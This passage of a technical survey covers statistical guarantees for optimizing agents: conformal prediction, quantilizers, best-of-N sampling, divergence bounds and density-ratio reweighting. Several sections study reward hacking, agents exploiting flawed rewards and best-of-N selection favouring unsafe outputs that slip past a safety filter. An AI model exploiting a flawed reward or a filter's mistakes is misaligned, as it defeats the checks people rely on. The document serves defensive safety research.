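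Another approach is to learn a score that makes localization unnecessary. In conformalized quantile regression, a model estimates a lower and an upper quantile of the outcome at each input, and the score measures how far the outcome falls outside that band. If the estimates were exact, a threshold of zero would give the right coverage at every input. Conrad and colleagues call a score pivotal if a single threshold gives the right coverage at every input. For a learned score that approximates a pivotal one, the error in learning the score replaces the bias term h^β in their bound.

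Laplante (2026), in *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores*, proved that, for independent draws from one distribution, split conformal prediction has the same coverage at every input, for all error rates and sample sizes, only if the score is pivotal, meaning that its distribution does not depend on the input. The coverage gap at an input is at most the largest difference between the score's distribution there and its overall distribution. In Laplante's example, the input x lies between 0 and 1, and errors are typically twice as large at x = 0 as at x = 1. With plentiful calibration data, a single 90% threshold then covers 80% of outcomes at x = 0 and 96% at x = 1. An agent that always chose x = 0 would have a 20% error rate, twice the permitted rate, even though the error distribution changes gradually with x.

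The simulations by Min and colleagues show how much a learned score can help. They used ten input dimensions, 500 calibration cases, 1,000 training cases and a 90% target, and measured the average distance between coverage at an input and 90%. The three settings differed in how the noise depended on the inputs:

| Method | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all inputs | 0.104 | 0.062 | 0.034 |
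| Guan's localized method | 0.102 | 0.056 | 0.032 |
| Score from linear quantile regression | 0.103 | 0.063 | 0.035 |
| Score from a quantile random forest | 0.098 | 0.030 | 0.017 |

Localization barely helped, as expected from the dimension calculation. The random forest halved the error in two settings but hardly reduced it in the first, where the noise depended on the inputs in a more complicated way. The linear model fitted the noise poorly and gave no real benefit. All the methods had average coverage close to 90%, so a user could not have told from the marginal guarantee which setting applied.

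A guarantee at each input requires the learned score to be accurate everywhere. Conrad and colleagues assume that its largest error over essentially all inputs is small with high probability. Training minimizes an average error, which can be tiny even if the model is badly wrong in a small region, and an optimizer may select inputs from that region. Standard methods for estimating quantiles achieve uniform accuracy under smoothness, but their error shrinks at the rate m^(−β/(2β+d)), where m is the number of training cases, β is the degree of smoothness and d is the input dimension. High dimension then increases the amount of training data needed, rather than the amount of calibration data. Avoiding this requires a further assumption, for example that the relevant quantiles depend on only a few features and that the network has found those features.

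### Why data cannot certify L and β

The localized methods run without knowing L or β, and their marginal guarantees do not depend on either constant, but a user who wants a numerical guarantee for a particular input needs both. The user can use data to establish a lower bound on L, for instance when two well-sampled neighbouring regions have very different error rates, but not an upper bound, because the distribution may change sharply between observations.

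In high dimensions, even fairly gradual changes in coverage can go undetected. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and β = 1. If L = 10, coverage can fall from 95% to zero over a distance of 0.095. A ball of that radius holds about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the inputs, so the chance that any of a million calibration cases lies in it is about 0.015%. If L = 1, the same fall would require a distance of 0.95, and a region that wide would be detected. A million cases are therefore not enough to tell whether L = 1 or whether L = 10 and coverage drops to zero somewhere in a small region.

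Cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out cases, does not solve this problem because no held-out cases fall in the pocket either. A user could assume that the distribution is no rougher between observations than it appears at them, but this is another smoothness assumption. The remaining option is to justify L from knowledge of the system. Physiology may justify a rough value for a patient's response to a dose. A value seems harder to justify for an agent that types commands into a computer, where changing one character can make a command delete a whole disk instead of a file.

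### Where there are no data

The bound by Conrad and colleagues also requires the input density to stay above a positive minimum, p_min. Where calibration inputs never occur, the density and the expected number of local calibration points are both zero, so the bound no longer applies. Even a normal distribution violates the condition, because its density falls towards zero in the tails. The condition also fails by definition when an agent enters a new kind of situation.

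In a region with no data, the randomized method with a fixed window returns the set of all outcomes. This is safe if the agent responds by declining to act, but then the agent can't do anything new. Widening the window until it reaches some data gives a finite set but introduces a bias of up to L(2h)^β.

Smoothness lets a coverage guarantee extend a limited distance from well-sampled inputs. If a threshold gives 95% coverage at a well-sampled input, its coverage at distance D from that input is at least 0.95 − L·D^β. With β = 1 and D = 0.1, this lower bound is 85% if L = 1, but negative and therefore useless if L = 10.

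## 2015–2026: limiting how far an optimizer moves from a trusted distribution

Smoothness assumptions support guarantees for inputs close to observed ones, but in high dimensions very few inputs are that close. Another assumption, which needs no measure of distance, limits how much more often an optimizer chooses inputs from any region than a trusted process did. It allows outcomes to change abruptly anywhere, so the model may still fail badly in some small regions.

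### The bounded-ratio inequality

Let P be the distribution of cases under a trusted process, one whose failure rate we know or accept, and let Q be the distribution of cases that the optimizer produces. Suppose the density ratio Q(a)/P(a) is at most B for every case a. Then for any loss L that is never negative,

E_Q[L] = Σ Q(a)·L(a) ≤ Σ B·P(a)·L(a) = B·E_P[L].

For continuous cases, integrals replace the sums. A rule that selects a share δ of ordinary cases makes each selected case 1/δ times as likely, so the α/δ limit for such a rule is a special case.

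The derivation doesn't depend on where the losses occur, how many dimensions the input has or what the optimizer maximizes. It also works if the optimizer has used the calibration data, as long as the ratio stays below B for every possible calibration set. The inequality then holds for each set and therefore on average. If prediction sets miss 0.5% of outcomes on ordinary cases, they miss at most 5% on the cases chosen by an optimizer with B = 10.

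The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, since all the loss may fall on cases that the optimizer makes exactly B times likelier.

This approach requires less data than assuming smoothness, and the amount doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. To keep the optimizer's failure rate below ε, the trusted process must fail at a rate below ε/B. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3B/ε independent trials without a failure, or 30,000 trials for B = 10 and ε = 0.1%.

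### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an agent with a built-in limit of this kind. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by estimated utility, keeps the top share q, and draws one of these at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 0.1, an action that has a 2% probability in the base distribution and falls wholly within the top share is chosen 20% of the time. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so B = 1/q. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, the expected cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution for q = 0.1, and at most 100 times for q = 0.01.

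The base distribution could weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. In MIRI's example, a system has to make money on the stock market. A maximizer whose utility function ignores market crashes might cause one along the way, but a quantilizer rarely will, provided that people rarely cause crashes.

Taylor also proved that no other method does better by this standard. Suppose a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action, makes some action t times as likely as the base distribution does. In the worst case, all the hidden cost comes from that action, and the policy's expected cost is t times the base cost. Only a limit on this ratio protects against every placement of the cost. Among all policies that keep the ratio at or below 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest estimated utility, because it gives the actions estimated to be best as much probability as the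 limit allows.

This explains two odd features of the design. A quantilizer randomizes because always taking a single action would make that action's ratio enormous, or infinite if actions are continuous. It also keeps the highest-scoring actions, although their scores are the most suspect. Dropping the top 1% from a 0.1-quantilizer would leave 9% of the base distribution and raise the ratio from 10 to 11.1, slightly weakening the worst-case bound. Cutting off the top helps only if we know that the errors are concentrated there. In the online discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, one contributor notes that someone who knew the exact distribution of the errors could calculate the best percentile and always take the action there. But small mistakes about the errors can change the calculated percentile a lot.

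Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, ran early experiments on three simulated tasks in which the agent saw only a flawed reward. For example, a simulated one-legged hopper earned reward for leaning forward, when the real aim was to stay up and move forward. Carey approximated quantilizers by training networks to imitate the human demonstrations that scored highest on the flawed reward, with q between 0.5 and 0.01. In all three tasks, the agents that maximized the flawed reward exploited it and did worse than the quantilizers on the real aim. But only the hopper with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations. On the other two tasks, driving a car up a hill and video pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied. Because the trained networks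 only approximated true quantilizers, the results are better evidence about how useful quantilization is than about whether the inequality holds.

### Picking the best of N samples

A more common way to optimize is to draw N independent candidates from a base policy and return the one with the highest score. Language model developers call this best-of-N sampling, and the score usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

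Best-of-N also has a bounded ratio. It can return action a only if at least one of the N candidates is a. The probability of this is at most N·P(a), because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound). Therefore B ≤ N, however the candidates are scored.

Suppose the base policy fails once in a million times. With N = 1,000, the failure rate is at most one in a thousand. With N = 1,000,000, the bound is 1 and says nothing. (The exact worst case is 1 − (1 − p)^N for a base failure rate p, which gives 63% here.)

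Choosing the best of ten candidates and using a 0.1-quantilizer both limit an action's probability to ten times its base probability. When scores have no ties, the quantilizer's choice lies on average at the 95th percentile of the base distribution, compared with the 91st for the best of ten. A quantilizer can also use more computing power without loosening the limit, for example by drawing 10,000 candidates and picking at random among the best 1,000. Each candidate then has at most a 1/1,000 chance of selection, and an action a appears 10,000·P(a) times on average, so its final probability is at most 10·P(a). Returning the best of the 10,000 would raise this limit to 10,000·P(a).

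### Maximum ratio, χ² and KL divergence

Engineers more often limit an average of the density ratio than its maximum. Write r(a) = Q(a)/P(a). Two common measures are

χ² = E_P[(r − 1)²] and KL = E_Q[ln r].

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that best-of-N sampling has a χ² divergence of at most (N − 1)²/(2N − 1) and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. For N = 10, these bounds are 4.26 and 1.40.

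The measures differ greatly in what they imply for rare failures. If the base failure rate is p, a χ² limit allows a failure rate of up to p + √(χ²·p(1 − p)), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A KL limit gives a bound of (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p), which shrinks extremely slowly. Making the failure a million times rarer, from one in a million to one in a trillion, only halves it. The following table shows the highest failure rate that each limit allows, when we know nothing else about the policy:

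| Base failure rate | Maximum ratio of 10 | χ² of 4.26 | KL of 1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 22% | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 21% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.21% | 13% |

Best-of-10 sampling satisfies all three limits, so the first column applies to it. The other columns apply to policies trained to stay within the same χ² or KL divergence but without a cap on the ratio. At N = 1,000 and a base failure rate of one in a million, the three figures are 0.1%, 2.2% and 48%.

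A single formula connects these cases. In *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* (Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis, 2013), the bound on the probability of an event amounts to

Q(failure) ≤ p^(1 − 1/k) · (E_P[r^k])^(1/k) for any k > 1.

At k = 2 this is essentially the χ² bound, with √p. As k grows, the right-hand side approaches B·p. As k falls to 1, which corresponds to the KL divergence, the right-hand side approaches 1 and the bound becomes useless. This agrees with Atar and colleagues' remark that the usual KL-based identity does not help with rare events. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, found the weakness of the second-moment version in a related problem. Their standard bound on the relative change in a rare event's probability, which they call rather useless, grows like 1/√p.

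KL limits can also fail when scores are unbounded. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if a reward model's errors have heavy tails, some policies earn arbitrarily high modelled reward under a KL penalty while doing no more good than the base model. Suppose that one in a trillion of the base model's outputs has a score that is a million too high. A policy that chooses such outputs 0.1% of the time makes them a billion times likelier. This raises its average score by 1,000 points but adds only about 0.001 × ln(10⁹) ≈ 0.02 to the KL divergence. Limiting each output's probability to 10 times its probability under the base model would reduce the gain from these outputs to 0.00001 points. The problem does not arise when errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but they expect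 that future ones may not be.

Experiments also favour χ² over KL, though by less than the table might suggest. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared the two as penalties in five environments where agents exploit a flawed reward, and χ² often worked better.

### Errors in a learned score

The χ² divergence is useful when the concern is a reward model's average error rather than one rare disaster. Let e be the model's root-mean-square error on outputs from the base policy. By Cauchy–Schwarz, its average absolute error on the optimizer's outputs is at most e·√(1 + χ²). For best-of-N, Mroueh's bound makes this limit roughly e·√(N/2). If rewards range from 0 to 1 and e = 0.01, the limit is about 0.07 at N = 100 and 0.71 at N = 10,000.

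Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used this kind of argument to ask how many samples to draw. They compare best-of-N with a good policy π* that it tries to match, and measure how well the base policy covers π*. Their coverage coefficient C is the average over π*'s outputs of the ratio between π* and the base policy, which equals 1 + χ². Ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of π* by at most

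C/N + e·√N.

With more samples, the first term shrinks because a good output is more likely to be among them, and the second grows because they include more outputs that the reward model overrates. Balancing the two terms gives a shortfall proportional to e^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N cannot do better in general. The best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to e. At e = 0.001, e^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times larger than e. Best-of-N reaches the better rate if the maximum ratio between π* and the base policy is small, but this maximum can be exponentially large even when the average ratio C is modest.

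Their alternative separates the number of samples from the strength of optimization. It weights each output by max(0, (score − λ)/β), where a larger β means weaker optimization and λ makes the weights average 1 under the base policy. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method's accuracy did not fall this way. If scores lie between 0 and R, the ideal weights never exceed 1 + R/β, so this method also has a maximum ratio, which does not depend on N.

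Another variant draws the final output at random from the N candidates, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score). A larger β means stronger optimization. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, found that drawing at random in this way helps most when the reward model is poor. For scores between 0 and 1, the variant's density ratio is at most e^β for any N, or 7.4 at β = 2.

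### An optimizer behind a safety filter

Many systems discard outputs that a learned safety model rejects, then return the highest-scoring output that remains. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied what happens to the unsafe outputs that the safety model accepts by mistake.

For a score threshold t, let a(t) be the probability that a single candidate is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let b(t) be the same probability for an unsafe candidate. The system certainly returns an unsafe output if at least one unsafe candidate that passed scores above t and no safe one does. It cannot do so in the opposite case. Wachi and colleagues therefore bound the probability of an unsafe choice from both sides:

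(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N ≤ P(unsafe choice) ≤ 1 − (1 − b)^N + (1 − a − b)^N.

The user may choose a different t for each bound to make it as tight as possible. Suppose that 1% of candidates are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe output. With t set to the top safe score, a = 0 and b = 0.01, so the lower bound is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 0.63 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 500. Best-of-N can therefore come close to the worst case that the union bound allows, even when the filter and the reward model are accurate on average.

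In a simulation, 39% of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The reward model's errors were five times as large for the unsafe candidates that passed as for the safe ones. The share of unsafe choices rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192. Choosing randomly among the candidates that passed kept the share near 2.5%.

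The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses to each of 714 harmful requests from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3 and used the HarmBench classifier to decide which were actually unsafe. With the Beaver reward model, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. Of that 13.4%, 11.7 percentage points came from requests where a safe response was available but an unsafe one scored higher. With the same candidates and filter but a different reward model, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8% at N = 256, so more selection made the system safer. The union bound would have allowed a 256-fold increase. How close a system comes to this worst case depends on how the reward model ranks the unsafe responses that the filter lets through.

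To get a guarantee that doesn't depend on N, Wachi and colleagues limit the χ² divergence from the filtered base distribution, meaning the base policy's outputs that pass the filter. If κ is the unsafe share of that distribution, then

|P(unsafe choice) − κ| ≤ √(χ²·κ(1 − κ)).

Their method uses the same kind of weights as Huang and colleagues' method, with scores clipped to a range of width R, which keeps χ² below R/β. But when κ = 9.1% and R/β = 4, the resulting bound still allows up to 67% of choices to be unsafe. The bound based on the maximum ratio of 5 allows up to 46%.

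Even with χ² = 0, the system returns an unsafe output with probability κ, because it samples from the filtered distribution. The limit restricts how strongly the optimizer favours the filter's mistakes but doesn't show which outputs are mistakes. With Skywork, the cautious method returned unsafe outputs more often than ordinary best-of-N at N = 256 (8.7% against 6.8%), because it followed a helpful ranking less closely. At κ = 9.1%, a maximum ratio of 11 or more gives no guarantee, so the filter must let through far fewer unsafe outputs before a limit on selection can provide much safety.

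*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an exact example with five possible outputs. Optimizing one flawed score lowered a policy's true reward from 0.31 to 0.04, even though the policy was restricted to a small family near the base distribution, because it could exploit the score's error without moving far from that distribution.

### The base distribution and the choice of q

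The strength of the guarantee depends on how safe the base policy is. The obvious choice is human behaviour, usually approximated by a model that imitates people, but such a model may take harmful actions that people would avoid. The inequality uses only one fact about the base policy, its harm rate, so the policy need not resemble human behaviour. Engineers can estimate that rate by running the policy and observing the results. This is practical if failures are tolerable during testing, but not if a single failure would be a catastrophe.

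Unusual tasks are a more serious difficulty. A quantilizer restricted to likely actions can't do something that people do less than 1% of the time, such as curing cancer. If the base policy succeeds with probability s and causes harm with probability p, a policy that always succeeds needs a ratio of at least 1/s, so its harm bound is at least p/s. With one success in a thousand attempts and one disaster in a million, the bound can be as low as 0.1%. If success is as rare as disaster, the bound is at least 100% and therefore useless. The method suits tasks where the base policy succeeds much more often than it causes harm.

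By the same reasoning, keeping harm below ε requires q to be at least p/ε. For p = one in a million and ε = 0.1%, that is 0.001. A larger q is safer but lowers estimated utility. An engineer who doesn't know p can't set q this way.

One objection is that a quantilizer is just an optimizer with a limited number of output bits. In a numbered list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution, at least one of the first few thousand is almost certainly in the top thousandth, and a few more than ten bits are enough to name it. An optimizer limited to that many bits could therefore do as well as a 0.001-quantilizer. According to this objection, if we wouldn't trust a superintelligent optimizer with such a short output, we shouldn't trust the quantilizer either.

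The equivalence concerns how well the two agents can perform, and it holds only up to a constant number of bits. Each extra bit doubles the permitted ratio, so a constant of 20 bits would loosen the harm bound by a factor of about a million. The union bound applies if the list consists of 2ⁿ fresh draws from a trusted distribution, because choosing the best of them is best-of-N sampling with N = 2ⁿ. It gives no protection when ten bits select among arbitrary computer programs, because one of the programs may itself be a powerful optimizer. Still, the objection shows that a small q is no safeguard if the base distribution gives noticeable probability to dangerous strategies.

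### Hidden benefits and repeated choices

The inequality holds for unbounded losses if their average under the base policy is finite, but that average may be impossible to estimate when rare, enormous losses dominate it. The inequality can also fail if losses can be negative. Suppose half of the base actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. The average hidden effect is zero, but a 0.5-quantilizer might keep only the harmful half. Carey proved that no strategy except imitating the base distribution has any guarantee if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad and we know only their average. Estimating harm without letting benefits offset it avoids this problem.

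Repeated choices weaken the guarantee much faster. If each step has a ratio of at most B, a sequence of T steps can be up to B^T times more likely than under the base policy. With B = 2, that factor can reach about a million after twenty steps. A series of mildly unusual actions can therefore lead to situations that the base policy would almost never reach. Consistent with this, *Correlated Proxies* reports that penalizing changes in how often the agent visits each state worked better in practice than penalizing changes in its action probabilities.

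One remedy is to apply the limit to whole plans by drawing complete sequences of actions from the base policy and selecting among them. This keeps the ratio for the entire sequence at B. But a total ratio of 1,000 spread evenly over twenty steps allows only 1.41 per step, so the agent must stay close to the base policy throughout. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* offers another remedy for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It replaces the unknown cost with an unknown penalty in the reward at each step, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best policy. The approach generalizes repeated quantilization under the assumption that costs in different rounds are independent. That assumption excludes harms that build up over several steps, such as an agent gaining access to a system in one step and misusing it in the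 next.

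## 2019–2026: reweighting calibration data by a density ratio

A guarantee based only on the density ratio's maximum must hold for every possible placement of the errors, so it is conservative. Someone who knows the ratio at every input can calibrate for the agent's cases directly. This also requires assuming covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes given an input stays the same.

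### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted conformal prediction to this setting by giving calibration cases unequal weights. Let P be the distribution of calibration inputs, Q the distribution of new inputs, and w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) the density ratio. For a new input x, the split version works as follows:

1. Give calibration case i the mass w(X_i)/T, where T = w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x).
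2. Place the remaining mass, w(x)/T, at infinity. It stands for the new case, whose score nobody knows yet.
3. Find the smallest score such that all scores up to and including it hold a total mass of at least 1 − α. Use it as the threshold. If the mass at infinity exceeds α, the threshold is infinite.
4. Return every outcome whose score at x is at most the threshold.

With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. Any constant factor in w cancels, so knowing the ratio up to a constant is enough.

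To see why the guarantee holds, suppose somebody shuffles all n + 1 cases, outcomes included, and hides which one is new. Without a shift, each case is equally likely to be the new one. With a shift, the probability that case i is the new one is proportional to

Q(x_i)·P(y_i | x_i) × (the product of P(x_j)·P(y_j | x_j) over all other cases j),

which equals w(x_i) times a product over all the cases. That product is the same for every i, so only w(x_i) matters. The new score therefore follows the weighted distribution of the n + 1 scores, and it lies at or below the (1−α)-quantile of that distribution with probability at least 1 − α. Moving the new score to infinity cannot spoil this. If the score was above the quantile, the quantile stays where it was, and if it was at or below, the quantile can only rise.

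The result holds for any number of calibration cases and any model. It is still a marginal guarantee, now averaged over Q instead of P. (Min and colleagues combine the weights with localization, which brings coverage at each input close to the target as the data grow, under smoothness conditions.)

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with five inputs and a 90% coverage target. In each of 5,000 random splits, they drew a shifted test set that favoured certain values of two inputs. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases, and weighting the calibration data by the true density ratio raised coverage to 90.8%.

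### Heavy cases and unbounded sets

An input that is much more common under Q than under P puts a lot of mass at infinity. Suppose there are 500 calibration cases with an average weight of 1, and the new case has a weight of 50. Its share of the mass is 50/(500 + 50), or about 9%. The remaining 91% is less than the 95% required at α = 0.05, so the prediction set contains every outcome. At this error rate, the set becomes finite once the calibration weights add up to at least 19 times the weight of the new case, which is 950 here.

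The rule is easiest to interpret for an agent that stays inside a region containing 0.1% of calibration inputs and otherwise behaves as before. The ratio is then 1,000 inside the region and zero outside, and the weighted method reduces to split conformal prediction on the calibration cases inside. The method needs 19 cases in the region, which requires about 19,000 calibration cases in total. With 500 calibration cases, there is a 61% chance that none are in the region.

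A user who knew only that the ratio is at most 1,000 would have to calibrate for an error rate of 0.005% on ordinary cases. That takes about as many cases as the weighted method, but the threshold would be the 99.995th percentile of all scores, whereas the weighted method uses the 95th percentile of scores in the region. Knowing the ratio itself therefore mainly makes the sets narrower.

If Q includes inputs that P can never produce, the density ratio and the prediction set are both infinite at those inputs, so the guarantee holds even when P and Q do not overlap.

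### Effective sample size

Unequal weights also make the threshold noisier, because a few heavy cases largely determine it. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w(X_i))² / Σ w(X_i)².

The effective sample size n_eff is close to n/(1 + χ²) for large n, because w averages 1 under P and w² averages 1 + χ². With a χ² divergence of 9, 1,000 calibration cases have an effective sample size of about 100, and coverage varies about three times as much from one calibration to the next as it would without the shift. Tibshirani and colleagues call the formula a heuristic, but in their experiment, the unweighted method run on unshifted data with n_eff calibration cases had nearly the same spread in coverage as the weighted method. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a lower bound showing that the χ² contribution comes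 from the shift itself, so a better analysis cannot remove it.

The divergence can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even when no single input shifts far. Suppose each of d independent, normally distributed inputs shifts by half a standard deviation. Then 1 + χ² = e^(d/4), and 1,000 calibration cases have an effective sample size of about 290 for d = 5, 82 for d = 10 and 7 for d = 20.

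The effective sample size computed from the observed weights can also be much too high. Suppose an agent spends 20% of its time in a region that holds 0.01% of calibration inputs. The ratio there is 2,000, and the true value of n/(1 + χ²) for 1,000 cases is about 2.5. But in 90% of calibration draws, no case lies in the region, so all the observed weights are equal and the formula gives an effective sample size of 1,000. With a known ratio, the prediction sets remain valid because any new case in the region gets an infinite set, which also serves as a warning. That warning may be missing if the ratio is estimated.

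### Estimating the ratio

Sometimes the density ratio doesn't have to be estimated. In a randomized trial, the researchers choose each patient's probability of treatment, which determines the density ratio between treated patients and all patients. Tibshirani and colleagues also describe a hospital that wants predictions for its patients from another hospital's data. If the two patient populations differ only in the proportion of women, the weights can be calculated from that proportion in each population. With 50% women in the calibration data and 80% among the new patients, the weights are 1.6 for women and 0.4 for men, however many other fields the records contain. A thousand calibration cases then have an effective sample size of about 735.

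Otherwise, the user can train a classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives input x a probability c(x) of being new, the odds c(x)/(1 − c(x)) estimate w(x) up to a constant. This requires many inputs from the new setting but no outcomes. In the wing-noise experiment, weights from logistic regression and from a random forest both gave 91.0% coverage. Logistic regression had an advantage there because the true ratio had exactly the form it assumes.

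Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, bounded the cost of an error in the weights. If the estimate ŵ has an average of 1 under P, coverage is at least

1 − α − ½·E_P|ŵ(X) − w(X)|.

The estimated ratio is the exact ratio for some distribution other than Q, and the guarantee holds in full for that distribution. The last term is the total variation distance between that distribution and Q, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. Suppose an agent spends 20% of its time in a region with 0.1% of the calibration inputs, so the true ratio there is 200. An estimate of 50 implies that the agent spends only 5% of its time there, which is 15 points too low. Even if the estimate has the right proportions everywhere else, the guaranteed coverage drops by the same 15 points, from 95% to 80%. The user can't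 calculate this loss because it depends on the true ratio, which is unknown.

An accurate model can make up for bad weights. Using scores from quantile regression, Lei and Candès proved that coverage approaches the target as the data grow if either the ratio or the outcome quantiles are estimated accurately. In simulations with 1,000 cases, 10 or 100 inputs and a 95% target, their method had almost exact coverage in all eight settings, while a popular Bayesian method had coverage below the target when the noise varied with the input. But these simulations tested only a very mild shift, since the probability of treatment ranged from 25% to 50% and the ratio therefore never exceeded 1.67.

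### Why estimates are worst where the ratio is largest

A density ratio is large where calibration cases are scarce compared with new ones, so its denominator has to be estimated from few cases. Suppose a region contains 0.1% of calibration inputs and the agent spends 20% of its time there, which makes the true ratio 200. A sample of 1,000 calibration cases will have none in that region 37% of the time, one 37% of the time, and more than one 26% of the time. Dividing the two observed shares then gives a ratio that is infinite in the first case, 200 in the second, and 100 or less in the third. More data from the agent doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the calibration count.

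Flexible classifiers have the same difficulty. About 2% of the time in the wing-noise experiment, the random forest estimated a probability of 1 that a case was new, which implies an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues avoided infinite weights by keeping the estimated probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) finds that, in general, unconstrained methods overestimate the ratio in regions where the new distribution has many cases and the calibration data has few or none. One or two calibration cases can then have most of the total weight, which sets the threshold close to their scores even if those scores are atypical.

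That paper's remedy is to learn a ratio capped at some value B and aim for slightly higher coverage. Capping the true ratio reduces coverage by at most E_P[max(0, w − B)], the part of the new distribution that lies above the cap. If this is 1%, aiming for 96% restores the 95% guarantee. But in the example with a ratio of 200, a cap of 50 removes 15% of the new distribution, and raising the target from 95% to 100% makes up for only 5 points of that. Capping therefore works only when the agent rarely goes where the ratio is extreme.

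### Knowing only limits on the ratio

A user can state a range for the density ratio instead of relying on one estimate. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, assume only that the ratio lies between a lower limit ℓ(x) and an upper limit u(x). The true ratio may depend on the outcome as well as the input, so their method also allows a limited change in how outcomes depend on inputs.

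The method uses the least favourable weights within the range. For each candidate threshold, calibration cases with scores at or below it get their lower limits as weights, while cases above it and the new case get their upper limits. The chosen threshold is the smallest score for which the cases at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. If the limits are correct, coverage is at least 1 − α for every distribution within them. If they are wrong, the loss of coverage depends on how far the true ratio lies outside them on average, so a wide range can compensate for errors in estimating the limits.

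Jin and colleagues developed this for hidden confounding. Suppose doctors gave a drug only to patients in critical condition and did not record the condition. The treated patients would do worse than other patients with identical records, and no reweighting of the records could correct for it. The method assumes that hidden factors change the odds of treatment by a factor of at most Γ, and the limits follow from this assumption. Because Γ cannot be estimated from the data, Jin and colleagues calculate for each person how large Γ would have to be to overturn the conclusion that the treatment helped.

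Jin and colleagues applied this to a study of a programme meant to improve students' attitudes to learning, with a permitted error rate of 10%. Overturning the conclusion would take a Γ above 1.05 for 20% of students, and above 2 for 7.2%. If Γ is at most 2, the guarantee limits wrong conclusions to 10% of all students, not 10% of a selected group, so it would still hold if the conclusions were wrong for all of the 7.2%. They therefore left inference about selected students to a companion paper.

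### Knowing only the size of the shift

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) requires even less knowledge of the new distribution, only that it lies within some divergence ρ of the old one. It seeks coverage for every distribution in this ball. The authors proved that the worst-case threshold is a higher quantile of the ordinary calibration scores, and that how much higher depends only on α, ρ and the type of divergence. For a χ² limit, the user sets the earlier bound on the failure rate, p + √(χ²·p(1 − p)), equal to α, solves for p and calibrates at level 1 − p, with a small correction for sample size. The shift may affect inputs, outcomes or both, but only its effect on the scores matters. A large change in inputs that have no bearing on the model's errors therefore does not reduce coverage.

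The price of knowing less is easiest to see for one and the same shift. Suppose the ratio lies between ½ and 2 at every input, which implies a χ² of at most 0.5. For 95% coverage:

| What the user knows | Quantile of the calibration scores | Fewest cases for a finite set |
|---|---|---|
| The exact ratio | 95%, weighted | 38 (for a new case of weight 2) |
| Limits of ½ and 2 | 98.7% | 76 |
| A χ² of at most 0.5 | 99.6% | about 240 |

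If the errors are normal with the same spread everywhere, the intervals in the second and third rows are 27% and 46% wider than those in the first. With heavy-tailed errors, the differences would be larger. The method of Jin and colleagues is somewhat more cautious than necessary here because it does not use the fact that the true ratios must average 1. A variant that does use it needs only the 97.5% quantile when data are plentiful, and Jin and colleagues proved that no lower quantile would protect against every distribution within the limits.

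The calibration requirements rise steeply for an optimizer. A χ² divergence of 4.26, the bound for best-of-10 sampling, requires the 99.94% quantile and about 1,740 calibration cases. Best-of-10 sampling also keeps the density ratio at or below 10, and using that bound instead requires only the 99.5% quantile and 199 cases.

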